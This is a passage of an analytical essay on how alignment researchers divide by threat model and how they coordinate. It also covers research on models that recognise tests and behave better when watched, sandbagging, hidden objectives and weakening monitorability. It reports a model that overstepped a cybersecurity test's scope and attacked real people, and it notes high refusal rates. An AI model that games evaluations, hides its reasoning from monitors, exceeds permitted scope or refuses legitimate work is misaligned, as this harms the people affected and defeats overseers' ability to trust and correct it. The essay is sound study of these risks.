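|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused | Detect a model that deliberately does badly on a test | Explain models well enough to use the explanations in training |
| Evaluations | Try to provoke deception with prompts and staged situations | Measure abilities before release and extrapolate the trend | Forecast misalignment early enough to justify slowing down |
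| Theory | Predict whether a model tells the truth only when it thinks it is in training | Estimate behaviour that is too rare to find by sampling | Develop methods that don't depend on people recognising bad behaviour |

You therefore can't work out someone's threat model from their job. In the FAR.AI interviews, seven people accepted some version of the misaligned AI takeover story, and two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner and Nora Belrose both study models' internals, as Hubinger recommends, but don't share his main fear. Turner, who has worked on steering models by changing their internal activations, thought an AI might take over because a person told it to, but not because of its own misaligned intent. Belrose, then head of interpretability at the non-profit EleutherAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. She was more worried about extreme inequality becoming permanent,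 which she put at about 5%.

These interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, so some views may have changed. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. The counts therefore show that these disagreements exist, but not how common each view is.

### Who counts as working on alignment

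Nguyen and Barnett (2026) claimed in *PSA* that almost nobody was working on alignment, which they defined as making sure that superintelligent AI has human values or follows human instructions. They posted it on 12 June on LessWrong, a discussion site that many alignment researchers use. Their original list of people working on alignment consisted of ARC, probably a new organisation called Sequent, and scattered individuals at universities or working independently.

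They classed evaluations, risk assessments, control and policy as indirect work. They also put efforts to understand misalignment in that category, though they thought those efforts might partly count. They weren't necessarily calling this a mistake, and noted that neither of them worked on alignment. They later described their title as unnecessarily provocative, narrowed it to people "directly working on superintelligent alignment", and added parts of Google DeepMind to the list.

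Christiano disagreed, even though his own organisation came first on the list. His estimate that a few hundred people do direct alignment work includes those researching how to supervise models, how training generalises, and interpretability. In his reply to *PSA*, he called it "a definitional stretch" to exclude incremental work because it might not scale indefinitely. He said the best way to work on alignment might be to build model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. But he also saw a real chance that other methods would break down if AI improved very quickly, and thought that machine-learning researchers and policymakers underrated foundational work.

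Another commenter gave the likely reasons for the narrower definition, without fully endorsing them. One is that we may learn little about superintelligent models from methods that work on today's models. Another is that people who try to fix today's models will be drawn to the easiest methods, which may be easy only because the models are weak. A different commenter thought theory had a poor record without experiments but still preferred it, because a failed experiment on superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

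One person said that theory was in a slump because companies had built capable AI without a theory of intelligence, and that alignment would presumably advance by trial and error too. Christiano replied that ARC plans to apply its methods to language models, and that many theorists had long thought such models could reach human-level ability. He had made a similar prediction ten years earlier.

The main disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones. One commenter described a middle position, in which alignment methods need to work only for the first superintelligent AIs, provided those AIs have time to work out how to align their successors. People who hold this view can regard work on today's models as a direct contribution, unlike those who expect a sharp break in how AI behaves.

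The two sides also defined the problem differently, which is a representational gap. "Almost nobody" and "a few hundred" can both be correct if the first covers only people working on methods for AI of any capability and the second includes people improving and studying current models.

The dispute doesn't split neatly between interpretability, evaluations and theory. Nguyen and Barnett put evaluations outside alignment and theory inside it, but the theory they counted includes ARC's, which is close to interpretability. And Christiano, a theorist, defended the incremental researchers. In *Returning to ARC*, he says building scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods.

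Leopold Aschenbrenner made an earlier version of this complaint in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), saying that far fewer people were working on the problem than outsiders assumed. But his view of theory was nearly the opposite, since he thought too much of the existing work was theory with little connection to real models. Whether someone says "nobody" works on alignment therefore depends partly on what they think would solve it.

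### The split within interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. Some take an ambitious approach and aim for nearly complete explanations. Others take a pragmatic approach and use partial insights wherever they help make AI safer.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) attacked many of the field's justifications before the pragmatic approach became prominent. Its starting point was a list of 20 possible benefits by Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. It identified the search for deception as the main reason for doing interpretability, and gave several reasons to doubt that the search would succeed:

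- The tools were too weak. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception, and the field had reached the second.
- A deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. Hubinger had compared it to a factory cleaning robot, which has no need to plan for finding itself in a jungle.
- Listing all of a model's features, the internal patterns that stand for particular concepts, wouldn't settle whether it was dangerous. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a model that helps people identify them, and harmless parts can combine into something harmful.
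- Ordinary prompting would probably reveal deception before interpretability did.

These arguments are all compatible with a model having hidden goals. Someone can fear deception as much as Hubinger does and still conclude from these arguments that more people should do evaluations. Hubinger's position is also consistent, because a tool can be both essential and extremely hard to build.

The pragmatic response keeps the threat model but is somewhat less ambitious. Google DeepMind's team wrote in late 2025 that it had changed its approach over the previous year. It no longer thinks researchers need a near-complete understanding of a model to make a significant difference, and it concedes that interpretability is weak at producing complete or precise explanations. The team therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model puts a security flaw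 into the code that monitors it, researchers can look for evidence that it was scheming in that instance, without having to prove that it would never scheme.

An imperfect tool can provide strong evidence that a model is scheming but much weaker evidence that it isn't. Suppose that one in ten incidents involves scheming and the rest involve confusion, and that a tool finds a telltale internal pattern in 60% of scheming models and 2% of confused ones. If it finds the pattern, the chance of scheming rises from 10% to (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 77%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to (0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.98) = 4%.

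The team also wants to help with other kinds of safety work. Models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes evaluations less reliable. Interpretability researchers can work on this evaluation problem by adjusting a model's internal activations to suppress that detection, so that it behaves more as it normally would.

Under the pragmatic approach, a team that keeps only the projects that improve a safety measure may drop slower work that would have taught it more about how models think. Internal methods also face strong competition on those measures. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that simply training on better data is an extremely strong alternative to changing a model's internals.

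Ambitious interpretability has a different advantage. A model trained to stop setting off a detector may learn to evade it and keep the behaviour the detector was meant to catch. Some researchers in ambitious interpretability want explanations that still hold under such training. Christiano thinks this approach is similar enough to ARC's agenda that people should judge the two in the same way, though he considers ARC's version significantly more likely to work. He groups most less ambitious interpretability work with research on how models generalise and on detecting misalignment, and he counts evaluations as detection too.

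The theorists have a similar disagreement about how ambitious their work should be. In the discussion of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a critic who liked ARC's ideas wanted a more modest and collaborative agenda that would test and improve the assumptions behind existing interpretability, instead of aiming for a universal theory. Someone replying from ARC's side called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far.

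Some interpretability researchers have reasons for their work that have little to do with any threat model. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field partly for what it offers linguistics and cognitive science. He is optimistic that it will improve safety in the long run, but says it hasn't come close to doing so yet, and advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". His example is GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without using interpretability. If he were responsible for judging a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working.

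Potts's plan therefore combines the evaluator's methods with a milder form of the theorist's worry. More generally, ambition cuts across the three kinds of work. An ambitious interpretability researcher is closer to a theorist at ARC, while a pragmatic one is closer to an evaluator, so differences in ambition could weaken a divide between kinds of work.

### What surveys can and can't show

A survey could apply the third test. Suppose it asks nine researchers how likely current methods are to fail on superhuman AI. The three interpretability researchers answer 10%, 30% and 50%, the three evaluators 5%, 25% and 45%, and the three theorists 20%, 40% and 60%. The theorists are the most worried on average, at 40%, against 30% and 25% for the other two groups. But differences between the three averages account for only 350 of the total sum of squares of 2,750, or 13%. The other 87% is disagreement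 among people who do the same work, so these nine would fail the test for camps by a wide margin.

No published survey seems to provide real data for these figures. The closest thing to a survey of the field's leaders had 59 respondents, all due to attend a summit on existential risk. In February 2026, they estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Some of this spread comes from the wording. Several respondents pointed out that humans could lose control without the future being bad.

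The same people disagreed about whether to spend more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Those who saw an even chance of AI that could do over 90% of jobs arriving by 2032 leaned towards spending more, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Across the whole group, the average answer slightly favoured less spending (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2). They were much keener to spend more on the risk of people using AI to seize power (0.78).

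Timelines may therefore divide the field's leaders more than the kind of work does, but the survey didn't report results by kind of work. Respondents with shorter timelines also tended to give higher estimates of risk, though the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Respondents may also have considered how neglected each problem is when they answered the spending question, so someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger could still want the next dollar to go to a more neglected problem.

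The organisers also invited people from a particular part of the field. One critic objected that they had chosen people partly for their views and given them memos by prominent members of the same circle before asking their opinions. He guessed the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers replied that many people probably answered before reading the memos, but accepted that the effect was real.

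Other surveys compare safety researchers with people outside the field. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
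| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers differ from the others on most of these statements, which suggests they share a broad outlook. The gap is smallest on self-preservation, the statement closest to the idea of hidden goals.

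But these figures come from very few safety researchers. Field says they made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten people out of 111. The published percentages for all the occupations fit a total of 86 better, which would mean eight safety researchers. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example), so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

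Field also describes two "world views" among the experts, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is that certain answers correlate, but that could happen whether the experts form two separate groups or are spread evenly between the two extremes.

AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, surveyed a larger sample of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). The researchers considered evaluations and interpretability the most promising directions and theory the least promising, and they predicted that ranking accurately.

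Either agreement or camps could produce this ranking. If everyone favoured their own kind of work, the specialties with the most people would rank highest, and theory would come last because it has the fewest. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how theorists rate evaluations and how evaluators rate theory.

Researchers were worse at predicting one another's beliefs about AI itself. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. They also wrongly expected the community to see alignment work as incompatible with making AI more capable. People can therefore overestimate how much their beliefs differ from their colleagues'. Berg and colleagues have published the anonymised data, so someone could check whether people who favour theory have different timelines from people who favour evaluations.

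The most recent results come from polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI to care about all sentient beings. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) reports that 84% of the community agreed. A panel of 14 researchers was divided, with an average of 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought models would hide things only under strong training pressure or if they had a lot of control over training.

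If the 84% are right, interpretability is least reliable against the threat that best justifies it. But the 1,444 votes were spread over 15 polls, an average of about 96 each, and came from whoever chose to answer on a forum for effective altruists. A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists mainly study animal welfare or digital sentience. One respondent told CaML that their answers to many of the questions could have ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how it defined the terms. The results aren't broken down by kind of work, so they don't show whether interpretability researchers trust their own tools more than other people do.

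### Choosing work to fit beliefs, or picking up beliefs at work

If a better survey did find that researchers' threat models vary with the kind of work they do, this could be because people choose work that fits what they already believe, or because they come to share their colleagues' beliefs.

Christiano chose to return to ARC because he believes that existing methods could fail, sees little work on alternatives, and considers ARC the best backup plan. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, and estimates that its work over the next few years will cut the risk of takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

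However, his numbers imply a 70–80% chance that existing methods won't fundamentally break down. He is working on a scenario he thinks is less likely than not because he believes other people are neglecting it. Two of the people FAR.AI interviewed reasoned in nearly the opposite way. They wanted to concentrate on dangers from language models, however likely those were, because researchers can study language models now. A survey of which threats people work on could therefore find sharp divisions even if everyone agreed about which threats were likely.

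Personality provides some indirect evidence for choice. Berg et al. found that measures of personality and moral values predicted researchers' views on alignment better than chance. Personality is fairly stable in adulthood, so colleagues probably didn't create those differences. But personality could also affect how readily someone adopts a colleague's opinion, and the result is about views rather than kinds of work.

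Evidence for influence is just as indirect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose which safety problems to work on partly by asking where its tools had an advantage. A researcher who spends years on those problems may come to see them as the most important, but the team's choice of projects doesn't show that this has happened. Employers could have a similar effect. One commenter on *PSA* noted that people inside the large AI companies have relevant private information but also incentives that could bias them, and that the companies may attract people with particular views to begin with.

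Field randomly assigned each participant in his survey one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and asked about the same nine beliefs before and after. This method could separate influence from choice because participants couldn't pick the text that suited them. But reading a few pages is very different from spending years in a team, and it would be hard to randomly assign researchers to teams for that long.

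It would be more practical to ask new researchers about their threat models when they join the field and again a year or two later. If interpretability recruits already differ from evaluation recruits on their first day, choice of work explains at least part of the pattern. Such an initial difference is also one of the conditions for a lasting split in the simulations where people exchange arguments. If the two groups start out similar and diverge later, influence is the more likely explanation.

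The survey would have to follow individuals, because comparing group averages could be misleading. Suppose a team hires ten people, of whom seven put the chance of hidden goals at 60% and three put it at 10%, for an average of 45%. If the three sceptics leave during the first year, the average rises to 60%, and the team appears to have persuaded its recruits even though nobody has changed their mind.

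## What the divisions do to coordination in alignment research

Suppose a survey did find that interpretability researchers, evaluators and theorists hold different threat models. Whether that matters would depend on what it does to their work. A division could have four effects:

| Effect | What we would see |
|---|---|
| One group's results go unused | Evaluators judge a model without using relevant evidence about its internals, or interpretability researchers build tools that no evaluator needs |
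| Groups read the same result differently | They agree on the data but not on the danger, and more data of the same kind doesn't help |
| Groups compete for staff and computing power | One group's projects stall or close while another's grow |
| Separate approaches catch each other's errors | One group finds a mistake that another group's own checks missed |

Nobody seems to have counted how often any of these happens in alignment research. The evidence consists of individual cases, mostly from large companies and one government institute, so theorists barely appear in it.

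### When a model recognises a test

Evaluators most need help from interpretability when a model recognises a test, since its behaviour there may not match its behaviour in ordinary use.

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's study *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it, and other tests may arouse less suspicion. But this test left evaluators with very few runs in which the model showed no sign of suspicion.

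The tester in the earlier example saw no harmful behaviour in 3,000 trials and concluded that its rate was below one in a thousand. If the model had considered that it might be in a test in 96% of those trials, she would have only 120 trials in which it had not. Unless she could show that suspicion makes no difference to behaviour, she could then conclude only that the rate for an unsuspecting model was below about one in forty.

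Even those 120 trials may be misleading, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The institute (AISI) found that models can now do much more without written reasoning. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

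Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's objective did change its performance substantially, and a correct objective moved it in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

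In a small experiment on a newer model, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's result, though it seems to contradict it, because the added line hints at the objective as well as revealing the test. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

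Evaluators therefore need to know what a model believes about a test as well as how it behaves. If the model might hide that belief, they need interpretability researchers to look for it in the model's internals.

### What the internal evidence can do so far

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, combines behavioural tests with evidence from the model's internals. To find out how often the model recognised a simulated session, Anthropic's researchers used three main measures:

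- Probes look for patterns of internal activity associated with testing, monitoring and acting differently when observed.
- A natural language autoencoder turns internal activity into a written explanation, which a grader checks for awareness of a test.
- A follow-up question asks the model how likely it thinks it is that the session was artificial.

All three measures could distinguish simulated sessions from real ones and gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but they agreed only weakly with one another. For simulations built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores comparable to those for real use, while the other two measures showed markedly more awareness. An evaluator who used only the probes would judge these simulations realistic enough, while a colleague who used the autoencoder would conclude that they needed more work.

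The researchers also tried to make the model less aware of being tested by suppressing internal patterns in 200 scenarios. Suppressing the pattern associated with acting differently when observed made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. But suppressing some patterns unrelated to safety, such as the difference between two sentences about a train, changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount. The other two patterns associated with testing had smaller and less consistent effects. I take this as a reason to distrust good test results, not as an estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

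Interpretability researchers also depend on evaluators. They need transcripts of tests and of real use to calibrate their tools, but Anthropic has no reliable source of real transcripts comparable to its high-stakes tests. Without them, it can't check whether a model also suspects a test in real high-stakes situations. If the model does, its suspicion in high-stakes tests is less worrying, because the tests still match real use.

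Much of this work involves more than one camp. The same system card draws on outside tests by AISI and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour window of alignment testing before staff could use it in agentic tools, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's system card. The team involved included people from alignment and interpretability.

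Theory is much harder to find in the Mythos 5 card, whose table of contents has no entry for a formal guarantee about the model's behaviour. This is probably because theorists can't yet offer one for a model of this size, though it could instead be that Anthropic ignores their results.

One group can also report results in a form another can't use. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test affected what the model did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, the level at which awareness influences a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in those choices. An evaluator therefore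 can't use the 43% to correct a test score.

Anthropic's 43% and AISI's 96% can both be correct, because the groups used different tests and counted different things. AISI counted runs in which the model considered the possibility of a test, while Anthropic counted transcripts in which awareness influenced a choice.

### One incident, two explanations

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test at AISI and targeted people unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) and Anthropic investigated separately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day in October as AISI's account.

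XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares findings from Anthropic and AISI. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they examined and that newer models showed far less of this behaviour. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the decline. AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

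Here, two groups read the same result differently, and repeating the test wouldn't settle the disagreement because both explanations predict good behaviour in tests. Suppressing the newer models' awareness of being tested might show which explanation is right, if the tools for doing so were more specific.

This is not a clear case of division between camps, though, because the disagreement was between a company and the government institute that had tested its model, and the company has an interest in the more flattering explanation. Both could also be partly right.

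AISI's investigators reached one conclusion that people with different threat models should be able to accept. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model recognises the test.

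### Joint audits and shared agendas

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested the value of combining different kinds of evidence. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from reward models, the systems that rate AI answers during training. They taught it about supposed flaws in these systems, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams who knew nothing about this training then looked for problems in the model.

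Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them they used interpretability, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

That is good evidence that researchers can combine these methods. But only one team had limited access, and it lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which it needed more, or whether its members were just less lucky.

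A later exercise was less encouraging. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The auditors could use behavioural tests, evidence from the models' internals and extra training, but they couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. Since they were free to use all three kinds of method, the problem in this case was the methods themselves.

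In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published their findings. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. Both companies studied behaviour, so the contact was between evaluators. The exercise is evidence against isolation between employers, but it doesn't show much about whether evaluators work with interpretability researchers.

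Interpretability has its own joint agenda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025). The paper has 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profits, including people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and a few who study neural networks through mathematical theories of learning. It covers interpretability's technical problems and what interpretability could do for monitoring and evaluation. But the people writing about what evaluators might need were mostly interpretability researchers themselves.

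The broadest agenda is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers include Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and AISI. One of its priorities is evaluations that still work when a model can tell it's being tested. Evaluators and people who fear hidden goals can both support this priority, which is close to the problem Anthropic's researchers were trying to solve with internal evidence.

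Joint authorship shows that people have been in contact, which is much weaker than agreeing on a threat model. A contributor only has to accept that each problem on the list deserves someone's time. Someone who thinks deception is the main danger and someone who thinks it is unlikely could both sign the list, then spend the next year on different problems. The Singapore contributors also took part as individuals, so their employers haven't committed to anything.

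The list of contributors includes nobody from the Alignment Research Center or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two of the best-known organizations working on alignment theory. Attendance at one meeting depends on invitations and travel, but their absence fits the earlier evidence that theorists are the most separate of the three groups.

### When safety teams lose staff or computing power

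Interpretability researchers and evaluators both need computing power to run large models, so it is the resource researchers are most likely to fight over. If they were competing for it, you would expect staff to complain that another research group had taken their share, but the best-known complaint is about something else.

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which was set up to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

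Leike blames commercial pressure. His team did several kinds of work, including interpretability and research on supervising stronger models, and all of it suffered. An outsider studying OpenAI could easily have mistaken this for a division between alignment researchers, because a team closed and its members scattered. This is one person's account, though, and he had just left after disagreeing with the company's leadership.

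MIRI moved away from technical research in 2024 because its leaders had come to believe that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time and that communications and policy had a better chance. Their view of the danger changed who did what, but the theorists had not lost a competition for staff or computing power.

No staff member seems to have published an account of a handoff that failed because interpretability researchers and evaluators had different threat models. This is at most weak evidence that such failures don't happen, because people rarely resign publicly over a tool nobody adopted, and many employees can't discuss internal projects. Still, the public cases don't support the idea that research divisions are the usual reason safety teams break up.

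### The case for keeping groups apart

If nobody knows which threat model is right, concentrating on the most likely one can be a mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the main danger is hidden goals, 30% that it is unmeasured abilities, and 20% that it is methods that stop working. Suppose also that the field has 30 researchers, and that n people working on the right problem have an n ÷ (n + 10) chance of solving it in time. Each person added to a problem then helps less than the one before.

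If all 30 work on hidden goals, the chance of success is 0.5 × 30/40 = 37.5%. If 15 work on hidden goals, 9 on unmeasured abilities and 6 on methods that stop working, it is:

0.5 × 15/25 + 0.3 × 9/19 + 0.2 × 6/16 = 51.7%

Splitting the researchers works better even though half of them work on something that is probably not the main danger. These numbers are invented, and concentrating the researchers on one problem would be better if a problem needed at least 20 people to produce any results. But Christiano reasoned the same way when he returned to a backup plan that he thinks will probably be unnecessary.

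This is an argument for different projects, but people can work on different projects while sharing an office and all their results. The best reason to keep groups apart is that independent groups make different mistakes. Suppose that a behavioural test and an internal probe each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of these models. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. If interpretability researchers calibrate a probe on the evaluators' own tests, it may miss some of the same models that those tests miss.

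Outsiders have caught errors. For example, Aranguri and Bloom found that one of the patterns Anthropic suppressed to make its models less aware of tests might also make a model more conversational and friendly. Anthropic corroborated this in some of its own experiments. If suppressing awareness also changes a model's manner, a change in its behaviour is much harder to interpret.

A second opinion is worth less when it relies on the first group's evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on behalf of METR, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Reviewers who have only a company's report can find faults in its argument, but they have little chance of noticing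 that an experiment behind it went wrong. AISI was better placed to notice such errors in the Mythos 5 case because it ran its own experiments.

Groups might reach better conclusions if they told one another less. Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, simulated scientists who choose between two methods using their own results and their colleagues'. When everyone saw everyone's results, an unlucky run with the better method could lead the whole community to abandon it. Communities with fewer links between scientists were slower, but they settled on the better method more often.

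*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later showed that this advantage appears only when the problem is hard, for instance because there are few scientists, their experiments are small or the methods are almost equally good. Alignment theory has few researchers and slow, ambiguous feedback, so it may have the same advantage. The argument is much weaker for evaluators trying to judge a model before its release date, because they can't wait years for a community to settle on the better method. Interpretability researchers may also already have evidence that would change the evaluators' decision.

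## What keeps a divided team working together

Specialists in a research group need to use one another's results while staying independent enough to catch one another's mistakes. A manager can try to achieve this by changing who works with whom, by making people less likely to see their team as a set of sides, or by changing how people who do see sides treat the other one. Researchers have tested remedies of each kind, mostly on students and company managers, but nobody seems to have tested any on alignment researchers.

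### Choosing who works together

A single hire can weaken a faultline, as the mathematician who shared a hiring date with the engineers did in an earlier example. But choosing recruits for this purpose has drawbacks. *Diversity faultlines, shared objectives, and top management team performance* (van Knippenberg, Dawson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a company that appoints a woman to its top management team only if her professional background matches everyone else's. This would avoid a faultline, but it would also put another barrier in front of women and shrink the pool of candidates for a job that is already hard to fill. The paper recommends managing the faultlines a team has instead of trying to avoid them through hiring.

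Assigning existing staff to projects avoids much of this problem, because nobody loses a job offer over it. Bahargam and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does this for large numbers of people. It counts what they call conflict triangles, each of which consists of two people who share an attribute and a third who doesn't. If r of a team's n members are engineers, for example, the number of conflict triangles with two engineers in them is:

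[r(r − 1) ÷ 2] × (n − r)

This is the number of pairs of engineers multiplied by the number of people who aren't engineers. Adding up these products for all disciplines gives the total for discipline, and the team's score is the average of such totals across all attributes. A team scores 0 if its members are all alike or all different.

The algorithm then looks for the set of teams with the lowest combined score:

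1. It divides everyone at random into teams of equal size.
2. It works out, for each person and each team, how high the team's score would be with that person in it.
3. It reassigns everyone, starting with the cheapest placements.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the combined score stops improving.

Bahargam and colleagues proved that finding the best way to divide people into teams is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large group. Their algorithm finds a good division that may not be the best. They tested it on random samples of 100 to 1,600 people from two sets of census records and a database of computer scientists. It produced lower faultline scores than two simpler methods on all three datasets, though its advantage shrank as the teams got larger. It took less than two minutes to divide 1,600 people into teams of five.

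However, the score doesn't measure whether attributes coincide. In both the aligned team (two older mathematicians and two newer engineers) and the crossed team, each attribute divides the members two against two, which produces four conflict triangles. Both teams therefore score 4, although the aligned team has a perfect faultline and the crossed team has no best place to divide. Averaging across attributes has the same drawback here as it does with Blau's index.

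A steeper penalty would fix this. Suppose a triangle that recurs on x attributes counts x² times. The aligned team has 4 triangles that recur on all three attributes, so it scores 4 × 9 = 36. The crossed team has 12 triangles that each occur on only one attribute, so it scores 12. Bahargam and colleagues allow other penalties, but their fast method for updating the score doesn't work with them. They defend the simple score with a run on student data, in which it fell almost in step with a score whose penalties they had estimated from the students' grades.

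They also computed the simple score for 85 existing teams of graduate students. It correlated at −0.21 with the team's project grade and −0.26 with members' satisfaction. The average silhouette width, which takes alignment into account, correlated at only −0.04 and 0.02. The students' grades may therefore have had more to do with how the team divided on single attributes, such as country of origin, than with faultlines. None of the teams that the algorithm created ever worked together, so there is no evidence that they would perform better.

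A group of twelve can be divided into four teams of three in only 15,400 ways, so a computer could score them all with any measure, even without a fast algorithm.

### Making the dividing line less useful

People can work in a divided team without thinking of it as divided. According to Van Knippenberg and colleagues, for a category to come to mind, it has to summarise the differences between people well and mean something to them. A team might divide perfectly by height without anyone caring, whereas gender comes with stereotypes that people already know.

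A team can weaken the divide between its subgroups by mixing them within each role. Suppose a team has two men who studied economics and two women who studied psychology. If both men gather data and both women write the report, their jobs give each pair one more thing in common. If one man and one woman share each job, everyone has a reason to talk to someone from the other pair.

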